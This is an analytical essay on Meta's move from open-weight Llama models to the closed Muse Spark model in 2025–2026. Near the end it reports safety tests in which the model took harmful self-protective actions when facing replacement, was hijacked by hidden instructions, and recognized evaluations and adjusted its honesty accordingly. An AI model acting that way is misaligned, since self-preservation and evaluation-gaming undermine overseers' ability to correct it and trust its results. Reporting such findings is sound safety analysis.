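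That would have made Behemoth an especially useful release for anyone who wanted to spread power over AI. Outsiders with a lot of computing power could have used it to make their own capable smaller models instead of waiting for the next release.

In April Meta wrote that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. The comparison was selective. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* points out that the same early version trailed OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zuckerberg called Behemoth "our first model that's sort of at the frontier", meaning among the most capable in the world.

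In mid-May the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Meta had delayed the release of Behemoth to the autumn or later (Dow Jones, *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model*, 2025). Meta's internal target had first been April, then June. Its engineers were struggling to improve the model much, and some staff doubted that it was enough of an advance on earlier ones to justify a release. Others worried that it would not live up to Meta's public claims. Senior executives blamed the team behind Llama 4 and were considering significant management changes.

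*Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) notes that Meta declined to comment and had never promised a release date. The Journal described similar delays to OpenAI's GPT-5 and a large Anthropic model. But Meta had also lost 11 of the 14 researchers who wrote the first LLaMA paper.

In 2024 Zuckerberg had said that Meta might not release a model if it was too dangerous or if giving it away stopped helping the company. The Journal's sources said the model was not good enough and mentioned neither of these reasons. In July the press reported that Meta was discussing whether to keep Behemoth closed, but by then the company had also changed who was in charge.

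### The Scale AI deal and the new laboratory

The change began when Meta decided to put Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old head of Scale AI, in charge of a new research laboratory. Scale AI prepares and labels the data that other companies use to train their models. On 10 June, Goldman (2025) described the decision in *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* as a bold bid for relevance against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

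The laboratory was to work towards superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields. People often use the word more loosely, though. Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Debuts Meta 'Superintelligence' Group, More Hires* (2025) describes Meta's goal as systems that do tasks as well as humans or better.

In June, Meta bought 49 per cent of Wang's company, Scale, in non-voting shares, according to PPC Land. Fortune (2025) gives the price as $14.3 billion and describes the investment as part of the deal to bring Wang to Meta. That price valued Scale at about $29 billion.

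Meta's shares in Scale carried no votes, so it had no formal say in how the company was run. But Meta now owned about half of a supplier to its competitors and had hired the supplier's former head. Zuckerberg praised Scale to his staff as "involved in the development of almost all leading models across the industry".

Fortune reported that Meta had also tried to buy Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, and Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, but that both had turned it down. Meta did recruit Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub and a prominent AI investor, reportedly after putting billions of dollars into his investment firm.

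Zuckerberg announced the new structure in a memo to employees on 30 June, which Fortune published in full. Meta Superintelligence Labs, or MSL, would contain all of Meta's existing AI work: the teams that built Llama, the product teams, and FAIR, its long-standing research group. It would also include a new laboratory to develop the next generation of models. Wang would lead MSL as Meta's first chief AI officer, with Friedman as his partner in charge of products and applied research. LeCun kept his separate post as chief AI scientist, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Reveals Meta Superintelligence Labs*.

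The memo also named eleven researchers and engineers who had joined or were about to. Judging by the careers Zuckerberg described, seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, a start-up that makes voice assistants. Several had helped build OpenAI's reasoning models, a kind of model Meta lacked. Another, Shengjia Zhao, had co-created ChatGPT.

At first, Meta planned to keep developing Llama. Zuckerberg wrote that he was excited about versions 4.1 and 4.2, and that the new laboratory would work in parallel "to get to the frontier in the next year or so". He thereby conceded that Meta was not yet at the frontier, although he had predicted in his 2024 letter that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from 2025.

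Zuckerberg told his staff that Meta was "uniquely positioned to deliver superintelligence to the world". He said that its business could pay for far more computing power than smaller laboratories had, that it knew how to build products for billions of people, and that it led the market for AI glasses. He added that Meta's structure let it act with "vastly greater conviction and boldness", presumably because he controls most of the shareholder votes.

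Zuckerberg did not mention open source in the memo. That is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, since the memo was about hiring and organisation. But he also used the memo to explain why Meta in particular should build superintelligence, and in 2024 he had presented openness as what set Meta apart from its rivals.

### What Meta paid for people and for chips

Newspapers focused most on the recruits' pay, the part of the spending with the weakest evidence. Meta's accounts give only totals. According to VectorShift's summary of its results, Meta put $15.1 billion into privately held companies, including Scale, in the second quarter of 2025, which is consistent with the reported price of $14.3 billion for the Scale investment. Meta also told investors that pay would be the second-largest cause of rising costs in 2026, after infrastructure, because it would be paying the AI specialists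 hired in 2025 for a full year. It gave no dollar figure for this increase.

The best-known figure for an individual came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million, according to Fortune. Altman was well placed to know what his employees had been offered, but he also had an interest in how people saw those who left. His figure is the top of a range of offers, so it doesn't show what Meta paid a typical recruit.

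Even if all eleven people in the memo had received $100 million bonuses, the total would have been $1.1 billion, less than six days of Meta's capital spending in 2025. That spending, which goes to long-lasting assets such as data centres and the chips inside them, was $72.2 billion for the year, according to The Desk (2026). A hundred such bonuses would have cost $10 billion, about a seventh of the year's capital spending.

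The Scale deal was much larger than the bonuses, equal to about a fifth of Meta's capital spending for the year. But Meta spent even more, $17.01 billion, on capital projects in the same quarter, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Q2 2025 earnings summary*.

Meta had planned most of this spending before it hired Wang. In January, days after DeepSeek released R1, it reaffirmed a plan to spend $60 billion to $65 billion during the year, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. By May the upper limit was $72 billion, and Meta ended up spending slightly more than that, compared with $28 billion in 2023. Nusca reports that most of the money was for AI projects, but some went to the data centres Meta needs to run its social networks and choose which advertisements to show.

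Advertising paid for Meta's capital spending, which took more than a third of the $200.97 billion in revenue the company reported for 2025. Few companies could fund that much from their own revenue, and a start-up would have to raise the money from investors or rent computers from someone who already had them.

### A large company as a counterweight

In July 2024, Zuckerberg argued that AI should not concentrate power in a few companies. Less than a year later, he told his staff that Meta's advantage was that it could afford more computing power than smaller laboratories. How much the two positions conflict depends partly on how much computing power matters in developing AI.

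In January 2025 some investors wondered whether DeepSeek had shown that Meta was wasting its money. Zuckerberg told them it was too early to say, but he would bet that the ability to build so much infrastructure would be "a major advantage", CNBC Africa reported. He later argued to Patel that DeepSeek was thrifty partly because American export controls had limited it to weaker chips. He said its engineers had spent time getting the most out of those chips that they could have spent on images or voice.

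If he is right, power over AI will tend to concentrate in the few companies that can afford enough chips, including Meta. DeepSeek is some evidence against him, since it caught up with Llama using far less computing power. But a company that can cheaply match the best model from a year earlier may still be unable to build the next leading model.

Meta's hiring spread expertise more evenly among the largest laboratories by moving people from OpenAI and Google to a weaker competitor, but it also raised the price of that expertise for everyone else. Fortune (2025) judged that Meta's moves had changed conditions for AI start-ups in particular, because they lacked its resources. If Safe Superintelligence and Perplexity had accepted Meta's acquisition approaches, there would have been two fewer independent companies.

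Meta answers that it has to be large to offer people an alternative. Zuckerberg put this most clearly in an August 2026 essay, which PPC Land quotes at length. He wrote that most other laboratories build AI mainly for organisations such as companies and governments, and warned that if those laboratories take the lead, "the balance of power will favor larger institutions over individuals". He claimed that Meta builds it mainly for individuals, and added that companies that want to give people more power must together build enough computing capacity to do so.

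This argument has some merit. If a few companies will build the most capable models whatever Meta does, another strong competitor makes it harder for any of them to dominate. If Meta had stayed behind, it could have released every model it made without weakening the leader's position much.

Any laboratory can say that things will go badly if its rivals win, and Meta is a large institution too. PPC Land points out that the essay never mentions advertising in more than 6,500 words. Meta's AI may be for individuals, but advertisers pay for it, and individuals and advertisers do not always want the same thing.

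Like Zuckerberg's 2024 complaint about Apple, the answer explains why Meta should have a good model of its own, but not why it should share one. A closed model from Meta gives people one more supplier to depend on. If Meta releases the weights, its advertising revenue pays for models that outsiders can keep, including many who could never have paid for the chips. Meta's spending is then much easier to reconcile with its argument against concentrated power. In the memo that founded MSL, Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence for everyone", but he did not promise that anyone else could have a copy.

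## July 2025: the "Personal Superintelligence" letter

On 14 July 2025, two weeks after Zuckerberg announced MSL, the New York Times reported that the lab's leaders were considering whether to keep Meta's best model closed. The newspaper said that Alexandr Wang and a few other senior members had discussed the week before whether to abandon Behemoth, the huge Llama 4 model that Meta had announced but never released, and develop a closed model instead.

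Investing.com summarised the article in *Meta's superintelligence lab considers shift to closed AI model* (2025). Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed its release because it performed poorly in-house. After Meta announced MSL, the teams working on Behemoth stopped running new tests on it. The discussions about a shift to a closed model were preliminary, and any change needed Zuckerberg's approval.

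The Times cited two people who knew about the matter. Siegler notes in *Open Source AI was the Path Forward*, an essay on the technology site Spyglass, that The Information backed up the report. He wonders whether opponents of the change were leaking the news to pressure Meta.

Poor performance would explain why Meta shelved Behemoth, but not why it might close its next model, since it could have trained a better one and released it openly. Quartz adds that, according to the Times, Meta executives had discussed "de-investing" in Llama and perhaps using closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That would have made Meta dependent on its rivals, which Zuckerberg had said in 2024 he wanted to avoid.

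A Meta spokesperson replied that the company's position on open source was "unchanged". The spokesperson said Meta would continue to release leading open models, had never released everything it developed, and expected to keep training "a mix of open and closed models".

The statement was accurate about the past. Meta had held back a mid-sized version of Llama 2, for example. But from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 it had published the largest model of each generation, and now its AI leaders were discussing whether to abandon the largest Llama 4 and keep its replacement private. Siegler dismissed the statement as an attempt to rewrite history, although he thought closing the best models might be the right business decision. He predicted, fairly accurately for 2026, that Meta would keep its newest models closed and release older and smaller ones selectively.

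### One sentence about open source

On 30 July, Zuckerberg set out his view in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of about 600 words. He wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves, and that superintelligence was in sight. Meta wanted everyone to have a personal version that would help them pursue their own goals. He claimed that others in the industry wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live on "a dole of its output".

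In July 2024 Zuckerberg had warned against leaving power with a small number of companies. He was still worried about power in the 2025 letter, but now he objected to what other companies wanted to do with AI. If three companies ran all the world's AI and each gave everybody a helpful assistant, they would achieve much of what he wanted in 2025, even though this is exactly the concentration of power he had warned against a year earlier.

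Zuckerberg mentioned open source once, near the end. He wrote that the benefits of superintelligence "should be shared with the world as broadly as possible", but that superintelligence would also raise new safety concerns. Meta would therefore have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". He then returned to the importance of empowering people.

That commits Meta to very little. A careful company could test every model and release them all, or publish one small model a year and keep the rest. Zuckerberg did not name a risk, such as help with hacking or biological weapons, or say how capable a model would have to be before Meta held it back. He also did not mention Behemoth or any other model, or say who would decide. Outsiders could fairly say that Meta had broken its word if it published a dangerous model without testing it, but not if it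 withheld a safe one.

It is also unclear when the extra care would begin. On a call with investors that afternoon (Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2025), Zuckerberg defined superintelligence as AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way". Meta had nothing close to that. He gave a much more modest example of self-improvement, in which teams at Meta had adapted Llama 4 to build agents that could help improve Facebook's algorithm, so far only in low volume. If this was an early sign of danger, outsiders already had much of the technology, because Meta had published two Llama 4 models. He may only have been giving notice about later models, but he did not say which ones.

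Some journalists reported a firmer decision than Zuckerberg had announced. Tom's Guide's *Zuckerberg reveals Meta's AI superintelligence breakthrough* said that Meta would no longer release its most advanced models, and SiliconANGLE's *Zuckerberg outlines Meta's vision for AI superintelligence* (2025) said that Zuckerberg would keep superintelligence proprietary, but he had not written either of these things.

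Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, read the sentence more cautiously, as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back open-sourcing. But she listed as one of the safety risks Zuckerberg's warning that AI could become a force for "replacing large swaths of society". In the letter, that warning comes later and is about why companies build AI. Keeping weights private would not prevent such replacement, since a company can automate people's jobs just as well with a closed model.

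### A service or a copy

In 2024 Zuckerberg had wanted to share the models themselves, but in the new letter he promised to share their benefits, which he expected most people to get from Meta. He wrote that the company could deliver new technology "to billions of people across our products". He predicted that glasses that see what their wearers see and hear what they hear would become people's main computers.

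Meta can reach far more people through its free apps than by publishing weights. It told investors that more than 3.4 billion people used at least one of its apps every day and more than a billion used its assistant, Meta AI, every month. Hardly any of them could run a large model at home. If the benefit of AI is help with homework or a letter to the landlord, a free app spreads it better than a 400-gigabyte file. The following spring, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, Meta was still arguing that free assistants inside WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram reached users more broadly than its rivals could.

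But people can use a service without controlling the model behind it. Suppose two bookkeepers each rely on an AI agent to answer clients and track deadlines. The first uses an agent that runs on Meta's servers. The second has downloaded the weights of a Meta model and runs it on a rented computer. Meta then announces that from next month it will train its AI on users' conversations and charge a monthly fee.

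The first bookkeeper can accept the new terms or leave. If she leaves, she loses the agent and may lose everything it has learned about her clients, unless Meta lets her take that. She cannot keep using last month's version on last month's terms, because Meta decides which version runs. Even if she stays, Meta can change how the agent behaves whenever it likes.

Nothing changes for the second bookkeeper. His copy sends no conversations to Meta, and he pays only for the computer. He must still follow the licence, but Meta cannot alter his copy or switch it off. If he dislikes the next model or its terms, he can keep using the old one.

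He has to maintain the system, and his model will gradually fall behind newer ones. If Meta keeps the next version closed and no other developer offers a good open one, he will eventually face the same choice as the first bookkeeper. And if his clients write to him on WhatsApp, Meta still controls how his agent can connect to it. But he has time to look for an alternative, and Meta knows he can refuse.

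The first bookkeeper would also gain from published weights, even if she never downloaded them, because other companies could offer agents built on the same model and she could switch to one. Without the weights, those companies would have to offer her a different model.

The change in terms is partly realistic. Axios reported in August 2026 that Meta's policies let it train on nearly every interaction with Meta AI, although it had recently added an incognito mode. Zuckerberg wrote that month that personal agents should have a fully private mode, in which not even Meta could see a user's information. Such a mode would resolve the first bookkeeper's worry about her clients' data, but Meta could still raise the price, change the agent or withdraw it.

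Zuckerberg unintentionally showed why this control matters when he said on the July 2025 call that he expected people without AI glasses, or some other way to use AI, to be at a "pretty significant cognitive disadvantage" compared with those around them. If he is right, going without AI will be a poor option, and a supplier that changes its terms will have a great deal of power over its customers.

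Meta also has a commercial reason to prefer a personal service. In *Mark Zuckerberg is Out of Ideas*, Dave Karpf (2025), who studies digital politics at George Washington University, pointed out that Meta has much more data on people's behaviour than OpenAI or Anthropic, and concluded that it would gain an advantage if AI became more personalised. An agent that "knows us deeply", as Zuckerberg put it, can draw on this data, while a downloaded model comes without it. But Meta could therefore publish the model and keep much of its advantage, which was roughly Zuckerberg's reasoning in 2024.

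### What Zuckerberg told investors

Doug Anmuth, an analyst at JPMorgan, asked on the call how Zuckerberg's thinking about open source had changed now that Meta was pursuing superintelligence and wanted greater returns on its spending. Zuckerberg said his thinking had not "particularly changed". He said Meta had always released some models and kept others, and that he expected it to keep doing both and to remain a leader in open source.

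He then gave two reasons for holding models back. The first was that some were becoming so big that few other people could use them, and Meta had to consider whether sharing these was helpful or "really just primarily helping competitors". The second was the safety concerns that would come with real superintelligence, the only reason he had mentioned in the letter that morning.

The point about size has some merit, since even in 2024 very few people could run Llama 3.1 405B. But those who can run such a model include universities, governments, cloud companies and smaller developers, the organisations most able to counterbalance the leading laboratories. They can also distil it into smaller models, and Zuckerberg had told Patel that this was Behemoth's main use.

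Zuckerberg's worry about competitors is harder to reconcile with the argument against concentrated power, which depends on rivals being able to build on a published model. If Meta releases only models that are no use to its competitors, it may help application developers but will do little to stop a few companies from dominating AI.

Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* contrasted the answer with Zuckerberg's 2024 letter, in which he dismissed the fear of giving away a technical advantage. By July 2025 Meta trailed the leading AI developers, so it had even less of an advantage to give away. The concern makes more sense for a future model good enough that rivals would want to learn from it.

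Siegler suggested that this might already have happened, with other developers distilling Llama into better models, "as DeepSeek may have done". He offered no evidence, but the possibility shows why a company might regret an open release that worked just as advocates of openness intended.

Zuckerberg also said Meta would first build AI products that reached billions of people and make money from them later, as it had with its social apps. Susan Li, the finance director, did not expect generative AI to bring in meaningful revenue in 2025 or 2026. But Zuckerberg said using Meta's chips to serve its own customers would pay much better than renting them out. In 2024 he had said he might reconsider openness if the model became "more of the product itself". A personal agent is much closer to a product than the models he was then comparing with server designs.

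Ron Josey of Citi asked how newer models would increase the use of Meta AI, "particularly with Behemoth coming online at some point". Zuckerberg talked about moving from Llama 4 to Llama 4.1 and did not mention Behemoth. He declined to say more about Meta's plans, so investors did not learn whether the Times was right.

When reporters asked after the letter whether Meta would restrict its best models, a spokesperson said that the company's position was unchanged and that it expected to train both open and closed models. *Meta may close future models over superintelligence risks* (Gülen, 2025) quotes the same statement, word for word, that Siegler had quoted two weeks earlier. Meta had therefore told the public nothing new, despite Zuckerberg's mention of being careful.

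### A break with 2024 or an old reservation

In *A Personal Read of 'Personal Superintelligence'*, Siegler summed up the letter's paragraph on open source as "Bye bye open source". He thought it settled the debate inside Meta, and that the company might still release something, but not its most advanced work. He also found it odd that Meta was only now treating safety as a reason to hold back, when much of the industry had raised the same worry at the start of the Llama project.

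The best evidence for a break is the change in how Zuckerberg argued about safety. In 2024 he argued that open models would be safer than the alternatives and that openness was necessary for a good future with AI. In 2025 he cited safety only as a reason for caution. He did not explain what was wrong with his earlier argument or repeat the warning that a few companies might end up with the power.

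However, Zuckerberg had never promised to release everything. Nolan and Gülen both recalled his 2024 warning that Meta might withhold a model with qualitatively new abilities. AI that surpassed people in every way would have such abilities. On this reading, the letter was an early warning that Meta might soon withhold a model, as it had always reserved the right to do. Zuckerberg's answer to Anmuth also fits what he had told Patel about releasing models only as long as it helped Meta.

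Both readings are partly right. Zuckerberg did not break a promise, because he had reserved the right to withhold models for safety or business reasons. But in 2024 he had presented release as Meta's normal policy and exceptions as something for the future. By the end of July 2025 it was unclear whether Meta would release its best model at all, although he had not identified a dangerous ability in any particular model. That was a change of policy, or at least preparation for one, and his earlier reservation does not explain the timing.

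The reports about Behemoth make safety a less convincing explanation for the timing, because the model's known problem was that it was not good enough. Zuckerberg could still have been sincerely worried about a stronger successor, and it would be reckless for a company to finish such a model before thinking about those worries. But Meta had at least two other motives: competition, which he had just told investors about, and the wish to build its own product.

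### What critics and advocates made of it

People who worried about dangerous AI welcomed the letter's sentence about being careful with open source more than the rest of it. At the end of that week, *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?*, in the newsletter Transformer, mocked Zuckerberg for promising smart glasses while other AI executives talked about curing cancer. It doubted that he understood or believed in superintelligence, but called his caution about open source a "glimmer of foresight".

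Most of Zuckerberg's letter describes a very good personal assistant, and it is hard to see why that would raise such new safety concerns. But he told investors that superintelligence means AI that exceeds people at everything, and a promise to be careful is far too vague for AI like that.

Transformer also quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who questioned the contrast between personal AI and automation. Adler pointed out that business owners would have personal superintelligence too, and that many of them will choose to use it to automate other people's work. His objection applies to both open and closed models, because giving more people control of AI does not determine what they do with it or protect those who depend on them for work.

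Karpf, writing on 1 August, was more worried about what individuals would do to each other. He noted that people had already used AI for fake pornography and harassment, and asked how Meta would stop them. He expected little because, in his view, the company had severely weakened the teams responsible for users' safety. With a closed model, Meta could at least block such requests and ban repeat offenders, which it cannot do once someone has the weights. But this protection depends on Meta using that power, which Karpf plainly did not trust it to do.

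Advocates of open models had begun to respond before the letter. In mid-July, as Siegler noticed, Yann LeCun was sharing other people's posts about open-source AI on X, while on Threads, Meta's own network, he greeted Zuckerberg's superintelligence project with "Big plans". LeCun was still Meta's chief AI scientist and may have felt unable to criticise its plans directly. His argument against concentrated power had not changed, but he had aimed it mainly at governments that might ban open models, and now the threat to open models came from his employer.

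In early August, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and longtime advocate of open models, announced a campaign in Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* to encourage investment in open language models in the United States. He warned that the country was losing ground to China in open models. The campaign grew out of his earlier "American DeepSeek Project", so it was not simply a reply to Zuckerberg. If it succeeded, outsiders who wanted an American open model would depend less on what Meta chose to release.

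## August 2025 to July 2026: Meta's best models stay closed

In July 2025, Zuckerberg promised only to be careful about what Meta open-sourced. Over the next twelve months, MSL launched two versions of a new leading model, Muse Spark, without releasing the weights of either. Meta also began selling other companies access to the model, although Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that selling access was not Meta's business.

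### LeCun leaves

In August 2025 Wang divided MSL into four groups. He ran TBD Lab, a small team assigned to build the most capable models. The others were the research group FAIR, a product group under Friedman, and an infrastructure group. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from FAIR and the product and infrastructure groups, but none from TBD Lab.

LeCun announced in November that he would leave Meta to start a company. He said he wanted to build systems that learn how the physical world works, because he believes that language models, which learn mostly from text, will not lead to humanlike intelligence. In the interview where he criticised the Llama 4 tests, he also complained that Meta's new recruits were wholly committed to language models.

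His departure is therefore poor evidence of a protest against closed models, but Meta did lose the executive who had argued hardest that openness protects people from concentrated power. Llama was also becoming less prominent. Meta hardly mentioned it on its October call with investors, according to Benzinga's *Meta Resets AI, Hardware Plans* (2025).

### Avocado

In December, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) and CNBC reported that MSL's next model, code-named Avocado, might be closed. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that Meta could then sell access to it. Zuckerberg had become involved in the day-to-day work. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly working on a new AI model called 'Avocado'* adds that Wang, whose group was building the model, apparently favoured closed models. According to The Decoder, Bloomberg's sources also said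 that open releases had lost support inside Meta after the disappointment of Llama 4.

The same sources said Wang's team was using other companies' open-weight models to train Avocado, including Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen. If so, Meta was benefiting from its rivals' openness while preparing a model it might not share. Eight months earlier, Zuckerberg had told Patel that other developers might stop releasing models if Meta stopped. If they had, Meta would have been among those hurt. Using Qwen was also awkward, because Zuckerberg had warned Patel about relying on models with ties to a foreign government.

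Meta first planned Avocado for the end of 2025, then for early 2026. In March the New York Times reported another delay, because the model was weaker than Google's and others' at programming, reasoning and writing. The newspaper suggested that Meta might temporarily license Google's Gemini for its own products, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models*. Zuckerberg had built Llama to avoid depending on competitors in this way. MediaPost also described a compromise in which Meta would keep its next models closed at first, partly to manage safety risks, and release open versions later.

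That month Meta set up another AI engineering group, which reported to its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, rather than Wang. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, writes that many people saw this as Zuckerberg hedging his bets.

### Muse Spark

Meta launched Muse Spark, MSL's first model and apparently the one the press had been calling Avocado, on 8 April 2026. It was also Meta's first reasoning model, more than a year after DeepSeek had released an open one. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says the model can interpret images, use other software, and run several copies of itself on parts of a hard problem at once. Meta had spent nine months rebuilding its training methods, and said it could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation.

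By Meta's figures, the new model came close to its rivals but did not beat them overall. It scored 89.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (94.3), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (92.8) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (92.7). It came first on a hard test of medical questions, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4. Meta admitted that it was behind in programming and in long tasks that a model carries out on its own. Kahn advised waiting for independent tests, given what Meta had done with Llama 4's scores. Two months later, Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) called Muse Spark the company's most credible AI model yet, although Wang still faced criticism over his lack of experience.

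Nobody outside Meta could download it. People could use it on the Meta AI app and website, and a few chosen partners could try it through an API. Kahn pointed out that this made it even more closed than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which any developer could pay to build on. Meta's shares jumped 6 per cent, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026).

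Meta said it hoped to open-source future versions. Zuckerberg was firmer in a post quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), writing that the Muse family would include "new open source models". This still left him free to keep the strongest Muse model closed.

In July 2025, Zuckerberg told investors that some models were too big for outsiders to use. That point fits Muse Spark badly, since Meta described it as "small and fast by design". "Small" is relative here, because Muse Spark Open, which Meta released six months later, is far too big for a home computer, but many cloud companies and universities could have run a model of that size.

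### Wang's explanation

Wang gave his first interview about Muse Spark in May, in Core Memory's podcast *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026). That month he said the model was "not suitable for open sourcing" because of Meta's safety checks. In June he told Bloomberg that the model had "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", according to Telecom Live's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*. He singled out biology and said a number of other risks were also elevated.

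Outsiders can check this against the tests, many of which Meta published in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026. Before adding safeguards, Meta rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons. A model gets that rating if it could substantially help someone carry out one of the attacks Meta has described in advance, and Meta could not rule this out. It rated the risks from hacking and from loss of human control "moderate or lower". Wang was therefore right that biology was the main worry.

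Some of the concern came from tests of ordinary laboratory skill. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong, Muse Spark scored 49.7 per cent, well above the score for human experts. Llama 4 Maverick, the last leading model Meta had given away, was released a year earlier and scored 26.1 per cent.

Laboratory skill is useful to honest scientists too, so Meta also worked with the company Faculty on 44 tasks that would normally stop an attacker. The tasks cover making chemical weapons, making biological weapons, and planning and carrying out an attack. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task, and Meta called a model's answers "possibly enabling" if they earned at least half the points on average. Because models tend to refuse such questions, Meta used a version of Muse Spark without the usual safety training and gave every model instructions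 designed to overcome refusals. It also tested three unnamed open-weight models on the same tasks. The table shows the number of tasks on which Muse Spark and the strongest open-weight model reached the threshold.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Muse Spark | Strongest open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Biological threats | 16 | 8 | 9 |
| Planning and carrying out an attack | 13 | 12 | 12 |
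| Total | 44 | 30 | 29 |

(Meta's text gives 53 per cent for Muse Spark's biological result, but its chart shows eight tasks out of sixteen.)

These results justify worry about Muse Spark. A separate group of specialists read some of its answers and agreed that, without safeguards, it could make attacks easier. But anyone could already download a model that did almost exactly as well. Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that a release should be judged by how much danger it adds. By that standard, Muse Spark would add very little on these tests. The next-best open-weight model passed only 12 of the 44, so the tests are not simply too easy.

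The comparison has limits. Meta used the strongest open-weight model to mark all the answers, including that model's own, and AI judges can favour their own work. The models were tested without internet access or other tools, which might have helped some more than others. If two models fail on different tasks, an attacker with both is better off than an attacker with only one.

### What the safeguards depend on

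Meta brought the risk down to "moderate or lower" by removing some dangerous material from the model's training data, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and adding filters and monitoring to the Meta AI service. Meta AI refused 98 per cent of 501 dangerous biological requests, while Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, refused 21 per cent.

If Meta had released the model's weights, users could have avoided most of this protection, because the filters and monitoring run on Meta's computers and fine-tuning can undo the model's training to refuse requests. Only the gaps in the model's knowledge would have remained, and someone with the right material could have tried to fill those too.

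Meta did not measure how much protection would be left if it released the model's weights. Its tests assumed "a user without access to model weights", so they did not cover what a malicious user could do by fine-tuning Muse Spark. Meta based its judgment that the model was safe to offer as a service on these tests, but they do not show whether an open release would be safe.

How far they support Wang depends on the standard. Meta says in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that its updated safety framework applies equally to open models, API access and closed models. A model that is "high risk" without safeguards therefore needs safeguards that still work after release, and Meta had not shown that it had any. Wang's conclusion was correct by that standard, but it is much weaker if the standard is how Muse Spark compares with what attackers could already download.

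Some less publicised results also support Wang, because they show how the model behaves when people build agents on it. One set of tests puts an AI agent in situations where it can protect itself or its goals by doing harm, for example when someone plans to replace it. Muse Spark took harmful actions in 47.7 per cent of runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took none. It was also easier to hijack with instructions hidden in the material it read. On one test these attacks worked 11.7 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 0.2 per cent for Claude. Meta noted that the Meta AI service did not yet let the model act in these ways, but if Meta had released the weights, anyone who downloaded them could have built such an agent the same day.

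Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognized when it was being tested more often than any other model the group had observed. The model sometimes reasoned that it should be honest because it was being evaluated, which makes good results on honesty tests less reassuring. Meta checked whether this awareness affected the model's behaviour and found effects in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous abilities. It decided that the effects were no reason to delay the launch.

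Muse Spark's hacking ability was not a comparable reason to withhold its weights. The model solved 65.4 per cent of the challenges on Cybench, a standard hacking test, compared with 93 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. It also failed all ten tasks that required a complete attack across several computers.

The safety findings explain much less about why Meta began to favour a closed model. By Meta's account, the nine months of rebuilding that led to Muse Spark began around July 2025. That same month, the New York Times reported that MSL's leaders were already discussing closing their best model, so no test of Muse Spark can have prompted the discussion. The findings also did not rule out releasing a successor, since by August 2026 Meta was planning to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, as Fortune (2026) reported.

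### Selling access

On 9 July 2026 Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 and opened its Meta Model API to any developer in the United States in a paid preview. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta had never before charged businesses for access to one of its models.

Developers pay by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (De Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026) gives the price as $1.25 for each million tokens sent to the model and $4.25 for each million it produces, including those it uses while reasoning. A company would pay $210 for a month in which it sent 100 million tokens and the model produced 20 million. Zuckerberg said the price was about a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for comparable models.

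Developers' interest in Muse Spark 1.1 depended largely on how well it could program, since many of them buy AI for that work. A market analyst told the Reuters journalists Varghese and Paul that if the model could really compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's programming tools, Meta might finally have a clear way to earn money from its models. However, Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, reported that the model trailed both companies' best models on a measure of programming ability.

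Developers can switch from OpenAI or Anthropic to Meta by changing a couple of lines of code, because Meta's API accepts requests in the formats those companies use. They can leave Meta just as easily. A cheap service that is easy to join and leave puts pressure on rivals' prices, and to that extent it weakens the leading companies' hold. But unlike Llama's users, customers get no copy of the model to fall back on if Meta changes its terms.

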